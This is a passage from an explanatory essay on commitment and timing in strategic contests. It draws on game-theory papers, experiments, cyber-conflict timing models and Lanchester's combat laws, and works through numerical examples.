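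Suppose the 3 in the price formula is equally likely to become 3⅔ or 2⅓ after both firms have built their capacity. With low demand, the established firm would use only about 57 of its 80 units against a newcomer, and the newcomer would make a profit on average. Keeping the newcomer out would take about 103 units and reduce the established firm's average profit to about 3. The established firm still earns 12.5 if it lets the newcomer in, so it should now do that.

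Maskin proves more generally that a small amount of uncertainty either leaves the choice unchanged or moves it away from deterrence. Uncertainty gives the actor a reason to wait, and it also weakens the commitment, because the opponent knows the actor won't use everything it has built if conditions are bad.

### Opponents who back off and opponents who hit back

In the quantity game, a firm produces less when its rival produces more, so economists call the firms' quantities strategic substitutes. Prices are usually strategic complements, meaning that a firm wants to cut its price when its rival does. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) shows that this difference can determine whether aggressive behaviour brings a strategic benefit or a strategic cost.

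Suppose two firms set prices, and each sells 120 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Production again costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, both charge 40 and earn 3,200. If one firm first commits to an aggressive price of 30, its rival cuts its price to 37.50, and the committed firm earns only 2,925. If it instead commits to a mild price of 44, the rival raises its price to 41, and the committed firm earns 3,212. That is only 12 more than without the commitment, while the rival gains 162 and earns 3,362.

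The best commitment in this market is therefore to compete less fiercely. Bulow and colleagues find that firms in such markets deliberately underinvest in fixed costs, although earlier studies emphasized excess capacity.

The running example assumes that the opponent backs off. If an all-in commitment instead provokes the opponent and raises the chance of resistance from 0.4 to 0.5, the all-in plan averages only 10. It loses money if that chance rises above about 0.57. A large deployment of troops might persuade a neighbour to negotiate or to mobilize. The actor has to work out which response would serve the neighbour better, and a firmer commitment won't help if the neighbour is better off mobilizing.

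### Signalling resolve

The opponent may also doubt how much the actor cares about the outcome. An actor that would fight then wants to distinguish itself from one that is bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a state's leaders can do this. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty, usually from voters at home, that they will suffer only if they back down.

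Suppose a bluffer would gain 30 if the opponent gave way. To rule out bluffing, a sunk-cost signal must use up at least 30, and a resolved actor gives this up even when nobody challenges it. A penalty for backing down can also rule out bluffing, but a resolved actor never expects to incur it. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, and this difference helps explain why they do better on average by tying their hands with such a penalty. They also run a greater risk of war, because leaders who have made retreat so damaging will fight if challenged.

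A pure sunk cost only conveys information and does not affect "the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing" (Fearon's definition, quoted in Quek 2020, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*). Capacity in Dixit's model does affect that relative value, and so does military preparation. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. When a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. An opponent that sees troops moving therefore can't be sure that the other side is resolved, although it faces a stronger army.

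Quek adds two more kinds of signal. An actor can take on future costs that it will pay in any case, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. It can also pay costs now that it will recoup only by following through. In Quek's experiments, recoupable costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high. Much all-in commitment involves recoupable costs. For example, a firm that has built a factory to enter a market can recoup the money only by entering.

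### Commitments the opponent cannot see clearly

Schelling required a commitment to be visible, but he did not say how clearly the opponent has to see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads the leader's move.

The reasoning is easiest to see in an experimental game from *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998). The leader chooses a high or moderate output, and the follower then yields or stands firm. The table gives the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

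| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses high | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, it yields to high output and stands firm against moderate output. The leader therefore chooses high output and gets a payoff of 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always chooses high output. The follower would expect high output, so it would treat a report of moderate output as an error and yield anyway. The leader could then switch to moderate output and get 6.40. In the only equilibrium without randomization, the leader chooses moderate output and the follower stands firm whatever the report. The leader gets 3.20, the same as if it could not commit.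 The argument also holds if the report is wrong once in a million times.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomize. Another equilibrium exists that stays close to the leader's preferred outcome. With 1% noise, the leader chooses high 99% of the time and moderate 1% of the time. A report of moderate output is then as likely to be true as false, and the follower is indifferent between its two responses. It yields to such reports about 49% of the time, which is just enough to make the leader indifferent as well. It always yields to reports of high output. The leader averages about 4.78 with 1% noise and 4.60 with 10% noise, so it keeps most of its advantage.

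This equilibrium looks odd because the leader has to deviate at exactly the right rate to make the reports worth heeding. But it seems realistic that a follower that isn't completely sure what the leader will do has a reason to pay attention to evidence about it.

The same issue arises when the follower has to pay to see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, describe Várdy's 2004 result that any fee, however small, eliminates the leader's whole advantage in every equilibrium without randomization. A follower that is certain of the leader's move won't pay to check it, and a leader that knows the follower won't check has no reason to stick to high output.

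Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that this kind of certainty hardly ever exists outside a model. A real follower has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so it will spend some resources to observe the leader's move, and commitment can keep its value. They present this as a different perspective on known results, not as a new theorem about commitment. The argument is persuasive when the stakes are large compared with the resources needed to observe the move, but less so when the opponent has many rivals to watch and little time for each.

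In the paper's example, the follower either sees the leader's move perfectly or doesn't see it at all, and the leader doesn't know which. Two equal players earn 6 each, while a successful leader earns 7 and its follower 2. If the leader secretly held back and the follower still yielded, the leader would get 10. Without randomization, the leader can sustain its commitment only if the chance of being seen is at least 75%. Commitment can therefore survive a 25% chance of going unseen, whereas in Bagwell's result 1% noise was enough to destroy the advantage. The difference is that Bagwell's follower gets an unreliable report, which it can always dismiss as a mistake, while the follower here knows whether it has seen the move. An actor that wants to commit should therefore worry more about evidence that the opponent can explain away than about a modest chance that the opponent misses the evidence.

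### What people do in experiments

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's result at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1998. They assigned 120 economics undergraduates to three versions of the game above, with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds for money and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, leaders sealed their decisions in envelopes and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside of the envelope. Followers responded to that label before opening the envelope.

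The table gives the number of leaders, out of 20, who chose high output.

| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

The number of leaders choosing high output rose in the noisy versions, whereas under Bagwell's equilibrium it should have fallen towards zero. With 1% noise, almost every leader ended up choosing high. The number fell slightly in the version without noise, which Huck and Müller attribute mainly to boredom. In a longer session with 10% noise, three of the 11 leaders chose high in the first round, and nine did in each of the last three rounds. The other two said they thought moderate output was less risky.

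The followers' behaviour explains the trend. Across the noisy sessions, they stood firm against a report of high output in only 16 of 212 cases. They treated the report as true, although in Bagwell's equilibrium they should have ignored it. So the leaders gradually learned that commitment worked to their advantage.

This is good evidence that a little noise doesn't destroy commitment value in practice. However, each player had only two actions, and Huck and Müller suggest that with more choices the outcome might lie between the two predictions. The followers also received their reports without paying or searching for them, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where observation takes money or effort.

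For many decisions, the first round is more relevant than the last, because an actor that commits everything often does so only once. With 10% noise, most leaders first chose moderate output. But in the main session's first round, followers yielded to six of the seven leaders who chose high output. Inexperienced leaders seem to have underestimated how readily followers would believe them.

Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, tested a simplified version of Dixit's model in Barcelona. The incumbent could first pay half the cost of entering a market, which it could not recover. Then the incumbent and a potential entrant decided at the same time whether to compete. A player earned 120 points for competing alone and 60 for staying out, and both earned nothing if both competed. An incumbent that had paid in advance and then stayed out earned 30. The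 36 participants played 25 rounds, with new opponents and roles each time.

Incumbents paid in advance 42% of the time. When they did, the incumbent had the market to itself in 88% of cases and the entrant in 2%. Even when they didn't pay in advance, the incumbent had the market to itself in 56% of cases and the entrant in 12%. Many players seem to have assumed that the incumbent would take the market simply because it had the first move.

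Incumbents that paid in advance and then competed averaged about 103 points, compared with 80 for those that competed without paying in advance. However, part of the difference in market share arose because incumbents competed more often after paying (95% of the time) than otherwise (75%). Entrants competed less often against an incumbent that had paid, but that effect was not statistically significant. In the running example, an actor that expects resistance to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 should ask how much of that fall it would get just by being first.

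Brandts and colleagues also tried a game in which the entrant could pay in advance after seeing what the incumbent had done. In theory, this gives the entrant the advantage. An entrant that planned to stay out would not pay half the cost, so an incumbent that sees the payment should expect the entrant to compete and stay out itself. Most of the 72 participants did not play this way. The incumbent won the market in 45% of cases and the entrant in 15%, while in 27% both competed and got nothing. Incumbents earned the most, about 82 points on average, by paying in advance and competing whatever the entrant did, but they chose this strategy only 15% of the time.

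## When a rival may move first

Suppose a rival may take the prize in the running example while the actor runs its pilot. The actor then has to abandon the pilot and loses the usual 12 units. If the rival moves with probability q, the staged plan averages

37.2 − 0.6 × 82 × q = 37.2 − 49.2q,

because the actor ends at −12 instead of +70 in cases where the opponent would have given way. All-in commitment still averages 24, assuming that it secures the prize at once. The two plans are equal when q is about 27%. Above about 76%, the staged plan is worse than doing nothing.

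The threat of a rival limits how long a pilot can take. If the rival has a 10% chance of moving each month, the chance that it moves within three months is 27%. The threat also strengthens the case for a binding commitment. Without a rival, such a commitment had to lower the chance of resistance from 0.4 to about 0.31 to do better than the pilot, but with a 10% chance of pre-emption, lowering it to 0.34 is enough.

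A rival chooses when to move, so q should not be fixed as if the rival were a random hazard. Suppose the rival faces the same figures as the actor and sees the pilot begin. It averages 24 if it goes all in immediately, but 12.6 if it runs its own pilot and each side has an even chance of getting the prize. It will therefore go all in, which makes q close to 1. The actor can foresee this, so it goes all in too. If each has an even chance of getting there first, and the loser spends nothing, both average 12. They would have done slightly better if both had run pilots, but a side that ran a pilot alone would almost certainly lose the prize.

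### Undercutting

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how early the first firm moves when two firms can each adopt at any date. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, illustrate the reasoning with a technology whose price starts at 20,000 and falls by about 21% a year. A firm earns 440 a year while it is the only adopter, and each earns 300 a year once both have adopted. The discount rate is 10%.

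Backward induction starts with the second firm to adopt. Its rival has already adopted, so it can no longer be preempted, and it waits until the savings from further delay no longer exceed the profit it gives up. It therefore adopts in year 13, with a payoff of 577 in today's money. The first firm's payoff depends on when it adopts.

| Year in which the leader adopts | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
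|---|---|---|
| 11.4 | 611 | 577 |
| 11.0 | 608 | 577 |
| 10.5 | 595 | 577 |
| 10.1 | 576 | 577 |
| 10.0 | 570 | 577 |

A firm that was sure of going first would adopt in year 11.4. Its rival would then get a payoff of 577, but could get almost 611 by adopting just before it. The first firm can foresee this and move earlier still. Each firm keeps trying to move before the other until about year 10.1, because before then a firm would do better as the follower. The leader therefore adopts more than a year too soon and ends up no better off than the follower, which is called rent equalization.

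The leader still makes money in this example because the second adopter does. If the second adopter earned nothing, the leader's profit would, by the same reasoning, be zero.

The race depends on firms being able to react to each other. Steg (2016) notes in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that the race disappears in models where firms commit to adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole find that when pre-emption offers little gain, both firms may adopt together at a later date that suits them better.

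Adding a competitor can delay the first move. Suppose a third firm joins the example, and each firm earns 150 once all three have adopted. Being second is now much better than being third, so competition for second place brings the second adoption forward to about year 11. A firm that moved earlier would have the market to itself only briefly, and the extra profit wouldn't make up for the higher price of the technology. The first two firms therefore adopt together in year 11, almost a year later than the leader did in the two-firm case. This could look like copying, but the firms adopt together because each is trying to avoid being last.

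### Racing against unknown rivals

An actor seldom knows how soon a rival would be ready to move. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, model several investors who watch the value of one project rise and fall. The first to invest gets the project's value minus its own cost, and the others get nothing. Each investor knows its own cost, but only that the others' costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 80.

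Under the rule for a lone investor, someone with a cost of 60 should wait until the project is worth 90 or 108, depending on whether the best margin is 50% or 80%. With two rivals, the threshold is at most

(2 × 60 + 80)/3 ≈ 67.

An investor who holds out for a value v earns v − 60, but only if both rivals hold out for more. If they follow the same rule, this happens with probability ((80 − v)/20)². Holding out for 63 therefore earns 3 × 0.72 = 2.2 on average, holding out for 67 earns about 3.0, and holding out for 70 earns 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Holding out for 90 earns nothing, because no rival waits beyond 80. The true threshold is slightly below 67 because the project may also expire, which this calculation ignores.

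Competition cuts the margin from 30 or 48 to less than 7. It also removes most of the effect of uncertainty, so an investor with two rivals should act at almost the same point however volatile the project's value is.

Anderson and colleagues tested this with 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, using the same software as the earlier experiment on lone investors. Each student played 10 rounds alone, competed in randomly chosen groups of three for 25 rounds, and then played another 10 alone. The competitive rounds produced about 600 contests. The project's best lone margin was 50% for half the students and 80% for the other half.

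In the first block of solo rounds, the median student invested at a value of about 80 in the 50% condition and 87 in the 80% condition. When students competed, both medians fell to 66 or 67, and the difference between the conditions was no longer statistically significant. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the contests, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%. When the student with the second-lowest cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs usually differed by only two or three points.

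Two predictions fit the data less well. In theory, an investor's margin should fall by about 1 point for every 3 points of extra cost, since a high-cost investor has more rivals to fear. On a simple comparison, the students' margins did not vary with cost, but they seemed to fall in an analysis that gave more weight to cases with more money at stake. The theory also predicts stable behaviour over time, but margins started at about 7 or 8 points and shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round.

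These departures from the equilibrium strategy lost the students very little money. In simulations, a player who added the best fixed margin to every cost earned within a cent per round of what the equilibrium strategy earned. People seem to grasp the effect of competition faster than they learn the value of waiting. The software didn't let anyone invest below cost, so the experiment could not show whether a race would push people into investments that lose money.

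### When a rival's investment helps

In these models, the second investor can only hurt the first. Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, also consider cases where the second helps the first. Their earlier version (2003) gives the example of two shops on the same street, which compete for customers but can share delivery costs and may attract more shoppers together.

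The leader again invests at the point where leading and following are worth the same. Greater uncertainty makes both positions more valuable, because the follower can wait for better conditions and the leader stands to benefit from the follower's arrival without paying for it. If that benefit is large enough, leading gains more value than following. The two are then worth the same at a lower level of demand, so the first investment comes sooner.

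In their main illustration, the follower's arrival raises the leader's profit by 10%. The leader's threshold falls as volatility rises to about 1.75% a year, then rises. Their formula implies a total fall of only about 1%. At the 14% volatility used earlier for the lone investor, the follower would have to raise the leader's profit by about a third before more uncertainty could bring the first investment forward. That might happen with products that become much more useful as more firms adopt the same standard, but the condition is hard to meet in most markets.

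### Repeated commitments

Rivals often make a series of commitments instead of one. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) models two firms that can add capacity at any time, in steps as small as they like, while demand fluctuates.

Suppose each firm adds capacity whenever the price rises above some fixed level. If investment at that price were profitable, each firm would want to invest before the other. The only fixed level that can last is therefore the one at which new capacity earns only the required return, as under perfect competition. Steg calls this a "preemption trap".

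The firms can avoid the trap if each takes account of how much capacity the other has. In Steg's solution, both invest when the price reaches

break-even price + c/(capacity of the larger firm),

where c is a constant that sets how patient the firms are. Suppose the break-even price is 10, c is 200 and each firm has 100 units of capacity. Both then invest when the price reaches 12. If one firm seizes an extra 25 units, the trigger drops to 11.60, and its rival will also invest at lower prices from then on. This pushes down future prices, so neither firm gains by grabbing extra capacity. Investment stays profitable, although the margin shrinks towards zero as the firms grow.

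A rival may hold back from racing ahead if it expects each extra step to make the other side take its own next step sooner. An actor that commits in stages therefore has less to fear from such a rival, but only if each side can see what the other has committed. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that two firms investing repeatedly can keep their profits under a broad range of realistic conditions.

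### When it is better to go second

Suppose the prize in the running example is large enough for both the actor and its rival, and the opponent will respond to both in the same way. Whichever moves second can then watch how the opponent responds to the first. If the opponent gives way, the second mover goes ahead and gains 70. Otherwise it stays out, so its average gain is 0.6 × 70 = 42. Running its own pilot would gain it an average of 37.2, so each would prefer the other to go first.

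If each side waits for the other to start, they are in what economists call a war of attrition. Suppose each month of delay reduces both sides' payoffs by 1.2 units. In equilibrium, each side starts its pilot at a rate of about 25% a month, because a 25% chance of gaining 4.8 units by going second just offsets the 1.2 units lost by waiting. The first pilot starts after two months on average. Each side's expected payoff is 37.2 units, the same as if it had started at once, because on average the losses from delay cancel out the gains from going second.

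If the rival's success might shut the actor out, going second is better than running its own pilot only if the actor has at least about an 89% chance of still getting the +70, since 37.2 / 42 is about 0.89.

Firms in the same market can switch between waiting and racing to invest as demand changes. In Dahl and Stokkereit (2019), *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices*, the first firm to adopt a technology has a temporary monopoly. The second firm sees how profitable the technology is and can copy it at a lower cost. In the paper's example, the firms race to invest when demand lies in either of two separate ranges and are otherwise reluctant to go first. Rising demand could therefore start a race, stop it and later start another.

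A rival's inaction can also be a sign that a project is bad. In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) study firms that race for a single prize while each tests whether the project works. Suppose the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and by a certain date each firm has a 60% chance of discovering that a bad project is bad. A firm that has found no problem by then puts the chance of a good project at 71%. Suppose also that both firms plan to invest on that date unless they find a problem, and that each is equally likely to win if both invest. A firm that invests and wins should lower its estimate to 61%, because it was more likely to win if its rival had found a problem and quietly dropped out.

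If the firms had to publish their failures and neither had reported one, the estimate would be 86%. Firms in this model learn faster when failures are published, but they also invest sooner, and competition for the single prize still drives their expected profit to zero. Krieger (2021) found that drug companies are more likely to abandon a project after a rival with similar technology gives up, even though they then face less competition.

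### Telling a race from a waiting game

The test is whether the actor would be better off leading or following if somebody moved now. The answer can change over time (Steg 2016). In the technology example, following is better until about year 10.1, then leading is better until year 13. A contest can therefore turn into a race even if the rival's goals stay the same.

In many contests, moving first and moving second both have advantages. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, give the example of two firms planning to launch a new phone. The first to launch can build a loyal customer base, while the second may be able to sell a better phone that is cheaper to make. To compare these advantages, the actor needs to estimate how many customers would still be available to a latecomer and how much the latecomer could learn or copy from the leader.

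An actor deciding whether to move first should also consider who would suffer if the leader failed. An actor that would be unharmed has a reason to let someone else take the risk. That reason disappears in the race to build advanced AI modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where a disaster caused by the leader harms the follower just as much. The advantage of being second may also be temporary. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) describes a contest in which each side benefits from letting the other go first but is penalized for being last.

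An actor that mistakes a race for a waiting game loses the prize to its rival. In the running example, it ends at −12 when going all in would have averaged 24, so the mistake loses 36 units. An actor that goes all in when nobody was racing gives up only the 13.2 units that staging would have gained. Because the first mistake is almost three times as large, the actor should give up the pilot once the chance of losing the prize reaches 27%, well below 50%.

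Rushing unnecessarily is the smaller mistake, but it is harder to notice. An actor that rushed and succeeded may believe that its speed won the prize, when its rival was months away from being ready. It can check afterwards whether the rival had committed any resources or was waiting to copy the result. But even good feedback may not be enough to correct the mistake. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, students saw after every competitive round when each rival had tried to invest and at what value, yet they still accepted smaller and smaller margins. The best fixed margin against the way their rivals actually played was about 7.5 points, close to where they had started.

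## What a partial first move gives away or fails to achieve

Even with no rival in sight, a pilot can warn the opponent in time for it to prepare, a risk that the running example has left out so far. If the warning raises the chance of resistance to r, the staged plan averages

70(1 − r) − 12r = 70 − 82r.

An all-in commitment gives the opponent no warning, so it still faces a 0.4 chance of resistance and averages 24. The staged plan's average falls to 24 when r reaches about 0.56.

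This assumes that a warned opponent resists during the pilot, while the actor can still stop. An opponent might instead give way to the pilot and resist the main commitment, which leaves the actor at −70 instead of +70. If a share s of the opponents that give way to the pilot do this, the staged plan averages 37.2 − 84s and loses its advantage once s reaches about 16%. The overall chance of resistance is then only 0.49, so a warning does more damage when it leads opponents to resist after the decision to continue.

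### Resources that others learn to counter

Some resources work only until the other side finds out about them. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considers double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using one of them may expose it, so the owner has to decide when to use it and when to save it for a more important occasion. He illustrates the problem with a dice game in which waiting for a high roll costs money. On average, a player who acts on any roll gains $7, one who waits for a three or higher gains $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

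*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) developed this into a formula for computer attacks, but it fits any resource whose use teaches others to counter it. In each period, the actor knows the current stakes and how likely various stakes are in the future. Persistence, P, is the chance that an unused resource will still work in the next period. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work after the actor has used it. The discount factor, w, is today's value of one unit received a period later.

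The actor uses the resource whenever the stakes reach some threshold. Let q be the chance of this in any period, and G the average stakes when it happens. The value of the resource, V, is then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

The first term covers periods when the actor uses the resource, collects the stakes and may be able to use it again. The second covers periods when it waits. Solving for V gives

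V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes, the discount factor is 0.95, and stealth is 0.3. The table gives the resource's value for each threshold.

| Use the resource on a roll of | Average stakes when used | Value if persistence is 0.9 | Value if persistence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.5 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 2 or more | 4.0 | 5.38 | 4.88 |
| 3 or more | 4.5 | 5.71 | 4.60 |
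| 4 or more | 5.0 | 5.81 | 4.03 |
| 5 or more | 5.5 | 5.47 | 3.12 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.17 | 1.80 |

If persistence is 0.9, the actor should wait for a 4 or more. If persistence is 0.5, it should use the resource immediately, although waiting for a 2 is almost as good.

Using the resource lowers its chance of survival from P to S, which reduces its future value by w(P − S)V. The actor should accept this loss only if the current stakes are at least as large. At persistence 0.9 the loss is 0.95 × 0.6 × 5.81 = 3.3, so the resource is worth using for stakes of 4 but not 3. At persistence 0.5 the loss is 0.93, so even stakes of 1 are enough.

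Higher stealth makes the actor less patient, because using the resource is less likely to expose it. Doubling stealth to 0.6 lowers the first threshold from 4 to 3. Rare but very large stakes make the actor more patient. If the six faces of the die represented stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it should wait for a 16 or a 32. It would have no reason to wait if the stakes never changed.

A pilot usually uses the resource when the stakes are low. Suppose it exposes the resource as much as full use would but earns only 1 unit. With persistence of 0.9, the actor ends up 2.3 units worse off than if it had kept the resource hidden, a loss of about two fifths of the resource's total value. The pilot is worthwhile only if what the actor learns is worth more than this loss.

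The opponent may be saving a surprise of its own until the stakes are larger, so a pilot that meets no surprise is weak evidence about what will happen to the main commitment. Axelrod warns that leaders may become overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. He also notes that treaty drafters can sometimes divide implementation into stages with roughly equal stakes, as in a staged withdrawal of troops, so that neither side has an especially good moment to break the treaty. An actor could likewise even out the stakes across the stages of its own plan, since a tiny pilot followed by a huge second stage gives the opponent an obvious moment to wait for.

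### Four cases explained after the event

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four episodes, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on several undiscovered software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so they infer that it had low persistence. Its designers had also hidden it well and the stakes were high, so under the model, it was best to use it quickly. Another episode, Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, was easy to detect and seems to have been hasty. They attribute its timing to Iran's urgent wish to show that it was not passive.

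Chinese industrial espionage is harder to explain, because it went on when the stakes were not especially high. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its methods to become obsolete soon, or expected some targets to take years to notice.

In the last case, China supplied 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. When Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler in September 2010, China stopped exporting rare earths. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other importers then invested in production elsewhere. China's hold on the market could have lasted for years if China had not used it, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the country acted too early.

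These cases illustrate the concepts well but barely test the model. The actor moved early in all four. Axelrod and Iliev count three of these moves as agreeing with the model and the fourth as the actor's mistake. They inferred persistence, stealth and stakes after they knew what had happened, so they could have explained almost any timing.

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the original model leaves "stakes" vague, ignores the losses that follow discovery, and treats tomorrow's stakes as unrelated to today's. They fit their own model to the same four cases and reach some different explanations, which shows how much freedom there is in explaining them. In their main account of the espionage case, cutting persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 favours early use only slightly, while greater uncertainty about future gains favours it strongly. But they also chose their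 parameters after the event, and in their simulations they picked the best date for each random path after seeing the whole path, which no real decision-maker can do. A proper test would estimate persistence and stealth first and then predict when the actor would move.

### Showing a capability without losing it

Some moves are meant to be seen, like the commitments discussed earlier that work only if the opponent sees them. A capability must be visible to deter anyone, but revealing it may let opponents counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s, which the United States kept secret for fear that the Soviets would respond, for instance by building quieter submarines. After a spy ring revealed the methods, the Soviets did respond, and the United States took years to recover part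 of what it had lost.

Green and Long suggest asking whether the actor could replace the capability and how easily the opponent could counter it. Their example at one extreme is an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command. It was unique, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so secrecy was the obvious choice. Their example at the other extreme is the radio intercepts that the United States published in 1983 to show that the Soviets were lying about how they had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

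In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may not be able to respond. In the die example's terms, a capability that is hard to counter has high stealth, and losing one that can be duplicated does less damage.

Suppose that a demonstration in the running example lowers the chance of resistance from 0.4 to 0.1, unless the opponent finds a countermeasure before the actor commits, in which case it always resists. If the opponent finds one with probability c, the overall chance of resistance is 0.1 + 0.9c. Going all in after a demonstration is then better than going all in without one if c is below a third, but better than a pilot that gives no warning only if c is below about 23%.

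The actor may be able to show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets know in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft were effective but fed them false information about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering the aircraft. The deception may have helped, but part of the evidence for it comes from one of its architects, and the Soviets might have failed to find a countermeasure anyway.

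Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes a similar point about partial disclosure and adds that if secrecy keeps forces from practising with a weapon under realistic conditions, they may use it badly when they need it. A pilot can therefore be worth some exposure even if the actor learns nothing about the opponent. Exposure may also help the actor if the opponent uses up resources on countermeasures. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, treats this as a possible reason to reveal something, particularly if the opponent has an incomplete idea of what it is defending against.

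### First moves that are too weak

A pilot can also fail because it is too small. Suppose some opponents would give way to 100 units but can fight off 20. Against them, the actor stops after the pilot and loses 12 units instead of gaining 70, just as it does when a rival takes the prize during the pilot. Going all in therefore becomes better at the same threshold, when more than about 27% of the opponents that would give way to 100 units can fight off 20. Above about 47%, a failed pilot is such weak evidence that the actor should continue anyway, so the pilot only causes delay.

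The best-known model of why small forces do badly comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who published a series of articles on the subject in 1914, as Taylor (1985) recounts in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*. Suppose two forces, R and G, can each see and aim at the other. Every unit removes enemy units at a constant rate, so each side's losses are proportional to the size of the other:

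dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR,

where r and g measure how effective each side's units are. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law. A side's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its units but to the square of their number.

If 100 units fight 80 equally effective ones, the larger force wins with 60 units left, since 100² − 80² = 60². Its advantage grows as the battle goes on. If each unit removes a tenth of an enemy unit per round, the ratio between the forces rises from 1.25 to 1.31 after one round (92 against 70) and to 1.40 after two (85 against about 61).

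Now suppose the 100 units arrive as two groups of 50, and the second arrives after the 80 have destroyed the first. The 80 finish the first fight with about 62 units, because 80² − 50² = 3,900, and then destroy the second group with about 37 left. Had the 100 fought together, they would have won with 60 left. MacKay shows more generally that dividing a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N. The loss comes from fighting an undivided opponent. If both sides split their forces and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in a single battle.

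A small first group does less harm. If 20 units go first and fight until they are destroyed, the remaining 80 face about 77 opposing units and win with 20 left. The actor has then lost 80 units, instead of the 40 it would have lost by sending all of them together. If the first group has between about 23 and 76 units, the actor loses the battle. The actor will lose fewer units if the first group can retreat, and will do worse if the opponent can bring in reinforcements between the two fights.

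The linear law describes combat in which numbers don't compound in this way. It applies, for example, when each side fires at random into the area where the other is hiding. A smaller force is harder to hit, so each side's losses are proportional to the product of the two sizes, and the difference between the sizes stays constant. The 100 units then beat the 80 with 20 left. Splitting the 100 into two groups of 50 doesn't change this result, because the 80 beat the first group with 30 left, and the second group beats those 30 with 20 left.

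### How well the laws fit battles

Whether a divided force is weaker thus depends on which law is closer to the truth. The best evidence for the square law comes from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where a 1954 study by J. H. Engel found that it fit American losses reasonably well. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a more recent analysis in which the square law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data (an R² of 0.99), the linear law for 90% and a third, logarithmic law for 94%. Because all three laws fit the battle this well, the fit is weak evidence for which one is right.

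All three Lanchester laws fit larger battles less well. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used detailed daily data and found that none of the three fitted particularly well or consistently did better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also concludes that neither the linear nor the square law fits the Ardennes data. Horwood, MacKay and Price find that air combat, for which Lanchester intended his model, does not follow a square law and that attack and defence behave differently.

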